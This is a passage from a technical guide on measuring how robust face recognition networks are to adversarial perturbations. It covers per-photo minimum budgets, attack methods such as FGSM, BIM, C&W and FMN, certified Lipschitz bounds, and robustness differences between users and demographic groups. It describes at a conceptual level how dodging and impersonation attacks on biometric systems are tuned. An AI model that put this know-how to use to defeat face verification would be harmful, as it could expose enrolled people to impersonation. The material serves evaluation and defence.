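Step 1 of the algorithm identifies the pairs that the system already gets wrong, which have an LPB of zero. If the software skips that step and the attack succeeds at every budget, the search ends at 1/1024, which looks like a measurement of an extremely fragile photo.

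An LPB of zero indicates a recognition error, so it belongs in the results, but it does not measure how sensitive the photo is to small changes. Suppose a user's three photos have LPBs of 0, 1.6 and 1.7. The mean is 1.10 with the zero and 1.65 without it. The tester should report the number of photos with an LPB of zero separately and say whether the mean includes them.

At the other extreme, the attack may fail at every budget up to the cap. If the cap is 16, the tester should record the photo's LPB as "above 16", not as 16. Statisticians call such a result censored. Similarly, if a patient is still alive after five years, a medical study records the survival time as more than five years.

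Suppose another user's photos have LPBs of 1.2, 1.5 and above 16. Entering 16 for the third photo gives a mean of 6.23, but raising the cap to 32 could increase the mean to as much as 11.57 for the same photos. Dropping the third photo gives a mean of 1.35, which understates the user's robustness because it leaves out their strongest result. If the third photo is kept, the median is 1.5 with either cap.

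A censored result doesn't show that the photo is safe. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) compares attacking a network to looking for software bugs, where finding none doesn't prove there are none. With a high enough cap, a successful change certainly exists, because an ℓ∞ budget of 255 lets the attacker replace the whole picture with a stranger's face for dodging or the reference photo for impersonation. Cinà and colleagues therefore treat any failure with an unlimited budget as a sign that the attack was applied incorrectly. The benchmark's software records a success flag next to each distance, so testers can separate failed searches from real measurements.

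### Rounding to whole pixel values

Ordinary image files store only whole pixel values, but the attacks use fractional ones. The median ℓ∞ budget for ArcFace is 1.53, so the only changes a file can store within that budget are −1, 0 and +1. Rounding a change of 1.53 up to 2 exceeds the budget, while rounding it down to 1 may bring the photo back below the threshold.

ShawnXYang's code page for the benchmark lists white-box results as numerical arrays, which can hold fractions, and black-box results as PNG image files. The white-box budgets therefore describe numbers fed directly into a network. Someone who wants to upload a photo or present it at a gate needs one that still works after its pixel values are rounded to whole numbers.

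The tester should round each candidate photo to whole values before checking for success, and record the size of the rounded change. Under ℓ∞, the LPB is then a whole number, so there is no reason to bisect between 1 and 2. At typical budgets for ordinary face networks, most photos would score 1, 2 or 3, so many users would tie. The ℓ2 norm gives a finer scale because it also depends on how many values change. But rounding can weaken an ℓ2 attack more, since the attack may spread its change so thinly that much of it is less than half a level per value and is rounded away.

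### Attacks that look for the smallest change directly

Minimum-norm attacks minimize the size of the perturbation, so they don't need a preset budget. C&W, the oldest of the three below, still uses a binary search, but over the constant c that weights its penalty for not crossing the threshold.

A linear approximation shows what c does. Let m be the distance still needed to reach the threshold and g the gradient of D. For a change of ℓ2 size t in the best direction, C&W minimises

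t² + c × max(m − t‖g‖₂, 0)

Before the threshold, this expression is smallest at t = c‖g‖₂/2. Crossing the threshold requires t = m/‖g‖₂, so the attack fails if c is below 2m/‖g‖₂². Above that value, the minimum is at the threshold, and raising c makes no difference. In a real network, the distance changes nonlinearly and an unnecessarily large c can make the optimisation overshoot, so the software searches for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds.

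C&W needs a complete run for each value of c. Pintor and colleagues tried nine values with up to 250 steps each, which takes up to 2,250 gradients per image, about nine times as many as the traveller's search. Yang and colleagues used 100 steps per run.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) moves along the decision boundary towards the point nearest the original image. Like DeepFool, it uses a linear approximation of the boundary at each step, but it keeps looking for a closer point after crossing the boundary. Pintor and colleagues note that it converges in relatively few steps, though each step requires solving a fairly computation-heavy optimisation problem. Some implementations also need two backward passes per step, because they differentiate the scores of two classes separately. Face verification has only one quantity to differentiate, the distance D, so a version for faces could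 avoid the second pass.

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), from Pintor and colleagues, changes ε within a single run. Its authors wrote it for classifiers, but for dodging we can replace their loss with θ − D, which is positive until the photo crosses the threshold. Each step then works as follows:

1. If no altered photo has succeeded yet, set ε to the size of the current change plus (θ − D)/‖g‖_q. This is the first-order estimate of the LPB, applied at the current photo.
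2. If the current photo succeeds, save it if it is the closest so far and multiply ε by 1 − γ. If it fails after an earlier success, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
3. Take a gradient step that increases D, then shrink the change to fit within ε and keep all pixel values in range.

The factor γ starts at 0.05 or 0.3 and falls towards 0.0001, so the budget swings above and below the boundary by shrinking amounts. With γ at 0.05, a success at a budget of 1.50 lowers the budget to 1.425, a second success lowers it to 1.354, and a failure there raises it to 1.421. Each run starts from the photo the previous run produced, whereas every run in the binary search starts from the original.

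Like FGSM and BIM, FMN needs a random start if the reference is the clean version of the same photo. Mura and colleagues dropped the first-order estimate after finding that the estimate speeds up the early steps but barely affects the final result. Their version also chooses the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule separately for each network, and it found smaller changes on 12 robust image classifiers.

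These purpose-built attacks do not always beat a fixed-budget attack inside a search. Cinà and colleagues gave every method the same 2,000 queries. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, whose images are very small, BIM with a budget search scored 94.6%, while the best minimum-norm attack scored 90.8%. On the larger images of ImageNet, BIM scored 98.0% and the best minimum-norm attack 98.2%. Under ℓ2, a minimum-norm attack called DDN, which FMN generalises to other norms, ranked first on both datasets. The benchmark's procedure is therefore a reasonable choice for ℓ∞ budgets, but a tester who needs ℓ2 budgets should consider a minimum-norm attack.

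In the newest comparison, from July 2026, Scionis and colleagues ran seven minimum-norm attacks on 30 image classifiers and kept the smallest change that any attack found for each image. One of the seven, APGDmin, is a new version of APGD that adjusts its budget during the run, much as FMN does. They then built combinations that use fewer queries, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 per image. For ℓ∞, the 12,000-query combination uses 7,500 queries on APGDmin, 3,500 on an attack called PDPGD and 1,000 on FMN.

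On 13 classifiers not used to choose the combinations, the 4,000-query version scored 99.3% under ℓ∞ and 98.8% under ℓ2, where 100% means matching the full set of attacks. Tripling the queries raised both scores to 99.6%. Neither C&W nor FAB was in the set, although FAB is part of AutoAttack, the standard package used as a baseline. The classifiers had all been trained to resist attack, so the ranking of methods may differ on ordinary face networks.

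The combination that needs the fewest queries uses about eight times as many per photo as the traveller's search, which took 492 including the final checks. A tester doesn't need to run that many for every user. Scionis and colleagues point out that more queries can only lower the estimated distances, so a short test is enough to reject a classifier that looks clearly weaker than an established one. The same reasoning applies to users. If a quick search changes the decision about a photo with a budget of 0.6, the photo's true minimum is at most 0.6. The tester should therefore use the extra queries on photos that look robust after the quick search.

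### Using only the system's decisions

All of these methods need gradients, but a tester can also estimate the smallest change from a system that returns only "match" or "no match". In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) use an evolutionary search that starts from an image that already succeeds, either random noise for dodging or the target's photo for impersonation. The search makes small random changes biased towards the original photo, and keeps each new image that still succeeds and is closer to the original. The estimate is always an upper bound, but it can be far above the true value if the tester stops early. Dong and colleagues report that, for dodging against ArcFace with an older method of this kind, the distortion fell about a thousandfold between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. Byun (2022) made the evolutionary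 search considerably more efficient. Even so, a tester should compare users only at the same number of queries, because a user whose search stopped early will look more robust than they are.

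## How close the estimate is to the true minimum

Any successful attack, however poor, gives an upper bound on the true minimum perturbation, because the minimum cannot be larger than a change that works. For the traveller's photo, BIM's ℓ∞ budget of 1.37 is one such bound.

A failed attack proves much less. If BIM fails at a budget of 1.36, that shows only that the 20 altered photos it tried didn't work. An enormous number of others fit within the same budget, and one of them may cross the threshold. Even if each of the crop's 37,632 values can only stay the same or move one level up or down, the number of possible photos has almost 18,000 digits. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with provable robustness, makes the general point that tests against known attacks guarantee nothing about untested changes.

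A stronger attack can bring the upper bound down, but only a mathematical proof can provide a lower bound.

### Four attacks on the same networks

The best evidence on how much the choice of attack matters for face networks is still the 2020 benchmark, because Yang and colleagues ran several attacks on the same pairs of photos. They tested 15 networks trained without any defence against attack. Four were public networks, including FaceNet and ArcFace. Six had different architectures but the same loss function (the quantity that training minimises), and five had the same architecture but different loss functions.

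The photos came from LFW's standard test list of 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs. Yang and colleagues set each network's threshold to maximise its accuracy on LFW. The table gives median budgets for dodging on six of the networks, in normalised ℓ2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Network | FGSM | BIM | C&W | FGSM ÷ C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.53 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.94 |
| CosFace-IR | 1.33 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1.56 |
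| ShuffleNetV1 | 1.12 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 1.81 |
| ArcFace | 1.09 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.38 |
| AM-IR | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| FaceNet | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 1.70 |

For ResNet50, the median under FGSM is almost twice the median under C&W. The photos and the network are the same, so the attack causes the whole difference. C&W found the smallest ℓ2 changes on all 15 networks, for both dodging and impersonation. A fourth attack, a version of BIM with momentum, did slightly worse than plain BIM on every network.

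C&W's own medians are probably higher than the true ones, though we don't know by how much. Yang and colleagues gave C&W only 100 steps per run, and the newer attack DDN did best under ℓ2 in Cinà and colleagues' tests on image classifiers.

### How a weak attack changes a ranking

FGSM overestimates the budget by a factor that varies a lot between networks (last column of the table), so it does not rank them correctly. ShuffleNetV1 looks slightly more robust than ArcFace under FGSM (1.12 against 1.09) but is clearly weaker under C&W (0.62 against 0.79). AM-IR's rank changes even more, from 12th of the 15 networks under FGSM to sixth under C&W.

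Across all 15 networks, FGSM's medians are 28% to 94% higher than C&W's, and the rank correlation between the two sets is 0.79. BIM's medians are only 4% to 10% higher, with a rank correlation of 0.98. BIM is therefore nearly as good as C&W for ranking these networks, but FGSM isn't.

The likely reason is curvature. Unlike BIM, FGSM never corrects its initial direction, so it loses most where the distance D curves most.

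User rankings could reverse in the same way, although this is an inference, since Yang and colleagues compared networks, not people. Suppose the true mean is 0.70 for one user and 0.80 for another, and FGSM overestimates the first by 80% and the second by 40%. Their scores are then 1.26 and 1.12, so the weaker user appears more robust. Two users swap places when the ratio of their overestimation factors (here 1.8/1.4) is larger than the ratio of their true means (0.80/0.70). Even a fairly good attack can easily swap users whose scores differ by only a few per cent.

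The overestimates may well vary less among people on one network than among networks with different architectures. A tester can partly check this by scoring a sample of users with both FGSM and C&W and comparing the two rankings. If the rankings disagree, the FGSM ranking is unreliable. Agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because both attacks rely on gradients and the same problem may distort both rankings.

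### Misleading gradients

The benchmark's test of JPEG compression illustrates that problem. Some defences process every photo before it reaches the network, to try to remove small adversarial changes. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern.

The rounding is what causes trouble for an attack. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded values as they were, and occasionally makes one of them jump. The exact gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. An attacker has to replace it with an approximation or ignore the compression when calculating gradients, and either choice can point the attack in a poor direction. Yang and colleagues don't explain which method they used. Their median budgets for dodging, again in normalised ℓ2, were:

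| Defence | Accuracy on clean photos | FGSM | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (range over 15 networks) | 98.2–99.7% | 0.73–1.53 | 0.58–0.91 | 0.54–0.85 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.46 | 1.36 | 0.75 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.86 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 91.3% | 4.14 | 2.37 | 2.06 |

When measured with FGSM, a network with JPEG compression needs a change 60% larger than the most robust undefended network does, but with C&W it falls in the middle of the undefended range. The C&W result is decisive because the changes that attack found did work, so most of the apparent protection came from the failure of the weaker attacks.

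An attacker may use any approximation of the gradient to choose a direction for the perturbation, as long as the final check sends the altered photo through the real compression. A common approach is to calculate the gradient as if compression left the picture unchanged. A misleading gradient can make the upper bound on the minimum budget too high, but the bound is still valid.

A large gap between the results of weak and strong attacks is a warning that the estimate may be well above the true minimum. FGSM's median is 3.3 times C&W's for JPEG and 2.4 times for random resizing, but never more than 1.94 times for undefended networks. Random resizing also ranks ahead of adversarial training under FGSM but behind it under C&W. Even the C&W figure for random resizing may be well above the true minimum, because the attack follows the gradient for one random version of the picture while the network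 processes another. A stronger attack would average the gradient over many random versions. The tester would also have to decide what counts as success, since the same altered photo may match on one try and fail on the next.

According to Brau and colleagues, such defences usually hold up against the known attacks when first proposed, but a stronger or better-tuned attack later weakens them.

### Accuracy and robustness

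In Yang and colleagues' results for 15 networks, the more accurate networks tended to need larger changes. The rank correlation between accuracy and the C&W median is 0.78 for dodging and 0.44 for impersonation. These correlations suggest a weaker conclusion than the paper's, which was that highly accurate networks such as ArcFace and CosFace were not substantially more robust than the others.

The tendency isn't reliable, though. ArcFace and ShuffleNetV1 both have an accuracy of 99.5%, but their dodging medians are 0.79 and 0.62. AM-IR is less accurate, at 99.2%, but its median of 0.74 is higher than ShuffleNetV1's. The accuracies are also close together, and a difference of 0.1 percentage points is only six pairs of photos. The five most accurate networks all have more than 40 million parameters, so their size may explain their larger budgets.

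Yang and colleagues also found architecture more important than the loss function. The medians under C&W are consistent with this for dodging, ranging from 0.59 to 0.85 over seven architectures trained with one loss function, and from 0.70 to 0.85 over five loss functions on one architecture. For impersonation, however, the medians varied more with the loss function (0.49 to 0.71) than with the architecture (0.39 to 0.55).

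### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a much bigger difference than either. At each training step, the software attacks the current network and then trains it on the altered photos. Yang and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and nine attack steps of size 1, so each update took roughly ten times as many gradient calculations as an update in ordinary training.

For dodging with BIM under ℓ∞, the six adversarially trained networks had median budgets between 9.83 and 10.59, compared with 1.06 to 1.78 for the undefended networks. The improvement was smaller under ℓ2, which the networks had not been trained against. The C&W medians rose from 0.54–0.85 to 1.43–2.38 under that norm.

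In exchange, accuracy fell to between 85.0% and 91.3%, on a task where guessing would get 50%. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) gives a better idea of how such networks would perform in a real system. At a FAR of 0.1% on LFW, four adversarially trained networks from the benchmark's software accepted only 12.84% to 51.90% of genuine pairs. One of them, an ArcFace version, accepted 38.88%. At its most accurate threshold, it accepted 84.23% of genuine pairs but also 7.23% of impostor pairs.

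The same paper also has an example of a failed attack that proves little. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's scores achieved impersonation against this ArcFace version in 2.27% of cases after 20,000 iterations per attempt. When Yang and colleagues attacked the benchmark's adversarially trained ArcFace with C&W and the true gradients, half of their impostor pairs needed a normalised ℓ2 change of no more than 2.35. The 2025 test used a stricter threshold, which accounts for some of the difference, but someone who saw only the 2.27% could easily conclude that small changes almost never work.

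### Certified lower bounds

To prove that no small change works, we need a limit on how far a small change can move the embedding. A network f is Lipschitz with constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of images x and x′. In other words, the embedding never moves more than L times as far as the image does.

Both norms here are ordinary straight-line distances. D is a squared distance, so we take square roots first. Let d₀ = √D₀ be the starting distance between the embeddings of the photo x and the reference photo r, and let t = √θ be the threshold on the same scale. For any change δ, the triangle inequality gives

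‖f(x + δ) − f(r)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(r)‖ + ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ d₀ + L‖δ‖

The system accepts the pair as long as the left side is below t. That is certain if d₀ + L‖δ‖ < t, or

‖δ‖ < (t − d₀) / L

The right side is the certified radius. No attack can dodge recognition by changing the photo by less than this radius. For impersonation, the numerator is d₀ − t.

For the traveller, d₀ = √0.80 = 0.894 and t = √1.432 = 1.197, so t − d₀ = 0.302. Suppose we could prove that L is 1 (a made-up value) when we measure image changes in normalised ℓ2. The certified radius would then be 0.30. Suppose also that C&W succeeds on the photo with a change of 0.79, the median for ArcFace. The true minimum would then be between 0.30 and 0.79.

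The lower bound of 0.30 also holds under ℓ∞, because the normalised ℓ2 size of a change never exceeds its ℓ∞ size. BIM succeeded on this photo at 1.37, so the true ℓ∞ minimum is between 0.30 and 1.37.

The formula for the radius resembles the first-order estimate of the LPB, (θ − D₀)/‖g‖_q, but its denominator uses L instead of the gradient norm. The gradient g measures the network's sensitivity at one photo, and the sensitivity may be much higher a short distance away. L covers the worst case over all images, so the radius is guaranteed but usually small. Brau and colleagues note that the certificate underestimates the distance to the boundary wherever the output changes more slowly than L allows.

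A very small certificate therefore doesn't prove that a photo is fragile. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) tested three face networks on changes to the appearance of a face rather than pixel noise. The networks resisted PGD and FAB attacks well, but their certified accuracy under randomised smoothing was remarkably low. The paper concludes that stronger attacks could fool the networks. That may be true, but the low certified accuracy doesn't establish it, because the certificates may be too pessimistic.

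### Finding the Lipschitz constant

The hard part is finding a usable value of L. A network is a chain of layers, and the product of the layers' constants is always a valid L for the network. For a linear layer, the constant under ℓ2 is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the layer can stretch any vector. Most simple nonlinear functions between the linear layers have a constant of 1.

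The product grows quickly with the number of layers. If each of 50 layers can stretch a vector by at most 20%, the product is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, and the traveller's certified radius falls from 0.30 to 0.00003, which is too small to be useful. The true L is usually far lower than the product, because the product assumes that each layer's output points in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most.

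Systems that have to respond quickly can't compute the true minimum directly for networks of realistic size. Doing so would take a complete verifier, a program that either proves that no change within a given budget works or returns one that does. The binary search could then find the true minimum to any precision, because a failure at some budget would prove that the minimum is larger. But Brau and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete for common networks, which makes it too slow for this use.

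The alternative is to design the network so that L is known from the start. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz, and a certificate takes one forward pass. Training then has to produce large margins, since a known L is of little use if most pairs start close to the threshold. *LipSim* (2023) used this approach to measure how similar two images look to people. It trained a 1-Lipschitz network to imitate an existing network's embeddings, then fine-tuned it on human similarity judgements.

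### Certificates for face verification

Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, applied the idea to faces. Most earlier work on certificates was about classifiers, which score each class in a fixed list and choose one. A face verification system has to compare people who weren't in its training data, so it has no such list or scores. Paik and colleagues proved that a 1-Lipschitz network is enough for a certificate here too, and derived a certified radius for any pair of photos.

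The difficulty comes from the last step of the network, which scales every embedding to length one. The layers before it produce an unscaled vector h(x) of length N. Even if h is 1-Lipschitz, the scaled embedding may not be. A change of 0.1 in h(x) can turn a vector of length 1 by at most 5.7°, but a vector of length 0.2 by up to 30°. As N approaches zero, so does the change in h(x) needed to turn the embedding by a given angle.

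A little geometry shows the effect on the certificate. If h has constant L, a change of size ρ to the photo moves the vector by at most Lρ, which turns it by at most arcsin(Lρ/N) as long as Lρ is less than N. The attacker has to turn the traveller's embedding by 20.4°, so the certified radius is

N × sin(20.4°) / L = 0.35 × N / L

With L = 1, the certificate is 0.35 if N is 1 and 0.07 if N is 0.2. Two users with identical matching scores can therefore have very different certificates just because the network maps their photos to vectors of different lengths.

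This agrees with Paik and colleagues' finding that the certified radius is proportional to the length of the feature vector. Multiplying the output by ten would make every vector ten times longer but wouldn't increase the radius, because L would also grow tenfold. Paik and colleagues also proved that the radius any such network can achieve has an upper limit.

Typical face recognition systems had very small certified radii when trained with a method for certifiable robustness. This is probably because the usual loss functions for face recognition depend mainly on the angles between vectors, so they do little to make the vectors longer. Paik and colleagues proposed a different training method and reported large radii with it.

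Their certified network is much more accurate than the adversarially trained ones, though it was also trained on different data. It accepted 83.97% of LFW's genuine pairs at a FAR of 0.1% in the 2025 measurements in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*. That is still low, given that FaceNet, an old network with no defence, accepted 85.80% at the stricter FAR of 0.05% in Garofalo and colleagues' test. At its most accurate threshold, the certified network accepted 94.80% of genuine pairs and 3.2% of impostor pairs.

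A certificate also covers only small changes to a given photo, so it doesn't rule out attacks that generate a new face. The 2025 paper's main attack does this using the system's scores, and it fooled the certified network in 76% to 91% of attempts, depending on the kind of face generated.

### Comparing users with both bounds

With a certificate and an LPB for every photo, a tester can bracket each user's true mean. The mean of the certificates is a lower bound and the mean of the LPBs is an upper bound. Suppose three users have these brackets:

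| User | Mean certificate | Mean LPB |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 1.30 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The first user is certainly more robust than the third on these photos, because the first user's lower bound, 0.45, is above the third's upper bound, 0.40. A better attack cannot reverse that order. The second user's bracket overlaps both of the others, so the second user's rank could still change. On an ordinary face network, the provable certificates are close to zero, so practically all the brackets overlap, and a ranking of users depends entirely on how evenly the attack overestimates their scores.

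## What system-wide measures hide about individual users

With an LPB for every pair in a test set, a tester can work out the attack success rate at any budget without running the attack again. The attack succeeds on a pair within budget ε if the pair's LPB is at most ε, so for N pairs

attack success rate at ε = (number of pairs with LPB ≤ ε) / N

Plotted against ε, this gives Yang and colleagues' success-rate curve, which statisticians would call the cumulative distribution of the LPBs.

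The count can differ from the result of a single run because FGSM and BIM sometimes fail at a budget above a pair's LPB. The count is the better measure of risk because an attacker can use a smaller change than the budget allows.

The usual system-wide measures are all features of this one curve:

| Measure | Feature of the curve |
|---|---|
| Error rate on unaltered pairs | Height at a budget of 0 |
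| Attack success rate | Height at the chosen budget |
| Median LPB | Budget at which the height reaches 50% |
| Mean LPB | Area between the curve and the 100% line |

Accuracy therefore determines only where the curve starts. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of 15 networks, it only roughly predicted how fast the curve rose from there.

### What one number leaves out

Parlayıcı and colleagues ran their test of the momentum version of BIM at six budgets, using 300 photos. The differences between successive success rates show roughly how the LPBs are distributed, averaged over the four networks they tested:

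| ℓ∞ budget needed (0-to-255 scale) | Share of photos |
|---|---|
| Up to 8 | 3.2% |
| 8 to 12 | 22.0% |
| 12 to 16 | 34.4% |
| 16 to 21 | 24.9% |
| 21 to 26 | 8.7% |
| 26 to 32 | 3.1% |
| Above 32 | 3.7% |

The median lowest budget is about 15. On an average network, about 10 of the 300 photos need a budget of no more than 8, and about 11 still match at 32. A reader who saw only the attack's 59.6% success rate at a budget of 16 would not learn about either extreme.

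Comparing systems at a single budget can also mislead, because their ranking can change with the budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared four methods of training image classifiers to resist attack. Adversarial training had the lowest error rate of the four at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 (38%), but the highest at 8/255 (92%). They also proved that, for any two sets of budgets with none in common, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

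In a check of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one perturbation budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert and Göpfert, 2019) had already proposed reporting the whole curve of results across budgets instead.

Another problem with a single budget is that developers can train for it. On two datasets, Risse and colleagues saw the curves change slope at about the budget used in training, possibly because training had pushed the decision boundary just past that distance. If a face recognition benchmark always used a budget of 0.3, a developer could do well on it by raising users' LPBs from 0.29 to 0.31, which would barely improve their robustness.

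### Two systems with the same average

Suppose two systems have the same accuracy on unaltered photos and ten users each, with one pair of photos per user. Their LPBs are:

System A: 1.0 for all ten users

System B: 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.8, 1.8

Both have a mean of 1.0 and a median of 1.0. Their success rates are quite different:

| Budget | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
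| 0.3 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 80% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% |

At a budget of 0.3, the attack succeeds on none of the users in System A and a fifth of the users in System B. At 1.0, it succeeds on a much larger share of users in System A than in System B. A tester who reported only the mean, the median or the success rate at 1.0 would miss the two users in System B whose photos need a change only a fifth as large as the average.

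The full curve shows that these two users exist, but not who they are. Suppose the operator of System B installs a new network that gives the same ten LPBs, but the two people who had 0.2 now have 1.8 and the two who had 1.8 now have 0.2. The curve and every measure in the table of features above stay the same, even though two people can now be attacked with a ninth of the perturbation budget previously needed.

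Real test sets often have several pairs per person. If an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 pairs, with ten pairs from each of ten users, it may have succeeded on every pair from two users and none from the other eight, or on two pairs from each user. In the first case, two people are exposed whichever photo the attacker gets. In the second, everyone has a few weak photos, and better photos might solve the problem. The success rate is 20% in both cases, and the curves of success rate against budget can be identical.

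People with many photos may also dominate the curve. If a tester uses every possible genuine pair, someone with 20 photos contributes 190 pairs and someone with two photos contributes one. Averaging within each person first gives everyone equal weight.

### How much individual attackers differ

*Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (Li, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) found larger differences between real people than those in the made-up numbers for System B. The researchers attacked VGG-Face, a network that recognises 2,622 celebrities. Given a photo, it calculates a probability for each celebrity and picks the most probable one.

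Li and colleagues took a photo of one celebrity, the "attacker", and chose another celebrity as the target. Using a version of BIM with no preset budget, they kept adding small changes to the photo until the network identified it as the target. The size of the total change is roughly an impersonation LPB for the two people, though a stronger attack might find a smaller one. They measured it as the root mean square change per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale, equivalent to the normalised ℓ2 distance. In their example images, the noise was easy to see above 2.

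The amount of noise needed to make a photo of one person pass as another depends heavily on the target. A photo of the writer Michael Crichton needed a noise level of 0.88 to pass as A.J. Buckley, 1.65 to pass as Adam Buxton and 2.26 to pass as Boris Kodjoe.

For three attackers, Li and colleagues then tried all the other celebrities as targets and plotted the share within reach at each noise level. Each plot is a success-rate curve for one person. At level 2, the results were:

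| Attacker | Share of targets within reach | Approximate number of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Abbie Cornish | 58% | 1,520 |
| Aaron Yoo | 17.7% | 464 |
| A.R. Rahman | 6.5% | 170 |

In a separate experiment with random attackers and targets, the average at the same noise level was 39.9%, which describes none of the three well.

Li and colleagues suggest that the differences may come from the dataset, which contains more white people than people of other races. They describe Cornish as white, Yoo as Asian and Rahman as Indian. If they are right, an attacker's score depends partly on who else is enrolled, and Rahman's photo might do much better against a mostly Indian set of targets.

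Other results from the study fit this explanation. The average success rate at level 1.5 was 10.4% for random sets of 100 celebrities, but 25.65% when the attackers and targets were all young white men. At level 2, young white men could impersonate about 40% of young white women or older white men, but only 31.85% of young black men. More recently, *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* found that people who share an attribute such as gender or race occupy a common region of the embedding space, so an attacker may start closer to a target in the same group. However, Li and colleagues tested within-group impersonation only for young white men, so their results don't establish whether it is equally easy within other groups.

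They concluded from the averages that impersonating an arbitrary target without visible changes is hard. That is a fair summary for an attacker with one face and one target in mind, but it is less reassuring for a target. If the 10.4% average holds for the whole dataset, about 270 others in it could impersonate a typical celebrity at level 1.5.

### When one change has to work on several photos

Li and colleagues also looked for a single change that would make several photos of the same attacker pass as the target. Someone standing in front of a camera needs something closer to this, because pose and lighting vary. The average success rate at level 2 fell from 39.9% with one photo to 2.28% with two and 0.6% with three. With Crichton as the attacker and one particular target, the noise level needed rose from 1.75 to 3.60 and then to 7.89.

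Even if one photo has a low LPB, an attacker may be unable to use the corresponding change in practice. Averaging the LPBs of three photos doesn't capture this difficulty, because the change can differ for each photo. A tester who cares about the camera scenario should search for the smallest change that works on all the photos together and report its size separately.

The study's noise levels don't carry over to face verification. VGG-Face chooses from a closed set of identities, so the attacker has to make the target more probable than each of the other 2,621 celebrities, and adding or removing a celebrity could change the result. In verification, the attacker only has to bring one distance below a threshold. Yang and colleagues' median impersonation budgets under C&W were between 0.39 and 0.71 for the 11 undefended networks they trained themselves, whereas only about a tenth of Li and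 colleagues' attempts succeeded with a budget of 1.5 or less. The two studies also used different attacks and networks, so we can't say how much of the gap is due to the closed set. The large spread between attackers is still good reason to expect a large spread in verification too, but a tester would have to measure it.

### Robustness bias between groups

Researchers have more often compared groups of people than individuals. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, say that a classifier has robustness bias if the members of some group are significantly closer to its decision boundary, or significantly farther from it, than everyone else. For a group P and a distance τ, they measure the bias as

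RB(P, τ) = | Pr(d(x) > τ for x in P) − Pr(d(x) > τ for x not in P) |

where d(x) is the distance from photo x to the nearest decision boundary, or in other words the true minimum perturbation. Both probabilities include only photos that the classifier gets right without an attack. Each is the share of those photos that would survive a perfect attack with budget τ, so RB is the vertical gap between two success-rate curves.

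If Systems A and B were two groups of users in a single system, RB would be 0.2 at a distance of 0.3, because everyone in group A and 80% of group B would survive. At a distance of 1.0 it would be 0.4, but group A would be weaker. RB doesn't show this reversal because its formula takes an absolute value, so a tester should also report which group is weaker.

To avoid choosing a distance, Nanda and colleagues also compare the areas under the two survival curves:

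σ(P) = (area for P − area for the others) / area for the others

A negative value means that the group is less robust than the others. But the area under a survival curve is the mean distance, with photos the classifier already gets wrong counted as zero. Groups A and B have the same mean, so σ is zero for both, even though the attack at 0.3 succeeds only on people in group B. Averaging the distances hides this difference, which the curve was meant to show.

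(As printed, the formula for σ adds up the curves of all the other groups. Taken literally, this would give each of five equally robust groups a score of −0.75. The paper elsewhere describes the same kind of sum as a mean, so an average is probably what they used.)

### Estimating the distances

Nanda and colleagues estimated d(x) from above with DeepFool and C&W, and from below with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a photo and combines the classifier's answers. This produces a smoothed classifier and a radius within which its answer almost certainly stays the same. The radius applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original, so the two estimates aren't upper and lower bounds on the same distance.

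The methods were checked on logistic regression, which is simple enough for the distances to be calculated exactly. Each attack matched the exact calculation on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest for 125 of 151 groups from five datasets. Smoothing matched it for 101 groups, or 67%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. On neural networks, which had no exact answer to compare against, DeepFool and C&W gave the same result in 708 of 755 comparisons, though agreement between two gradient-based attacks isn't conclusive.

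Two of the datasets, UTKFace and Adience, contain faces. On UTKFace, photos labelled as showing black people tended to be less robust than the rest in all the fully trained networks, and photos labelled as showing Asian people tended to be more robust. On Adience, robustness barely differed between men and women. Other differences between groups varied a lot from one network to another, so a group's result on one network is weak evidence of its result on another.

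These networks predicted a person's age band, not their identity. Their accuracy was 66% to 71% on UTKFace, with five age bands, and 46% to 51% on Adience, with eight. A photo may be fragile because the person's apparent age is near the boundary between two bands. If one racial group includes more people near such boundaries, it will look less robust even if the network handles all groups' faces equally well. The results therefore show that robustness can differ between groups, but not which groups are easier to attack in face verification, which has no age bands.

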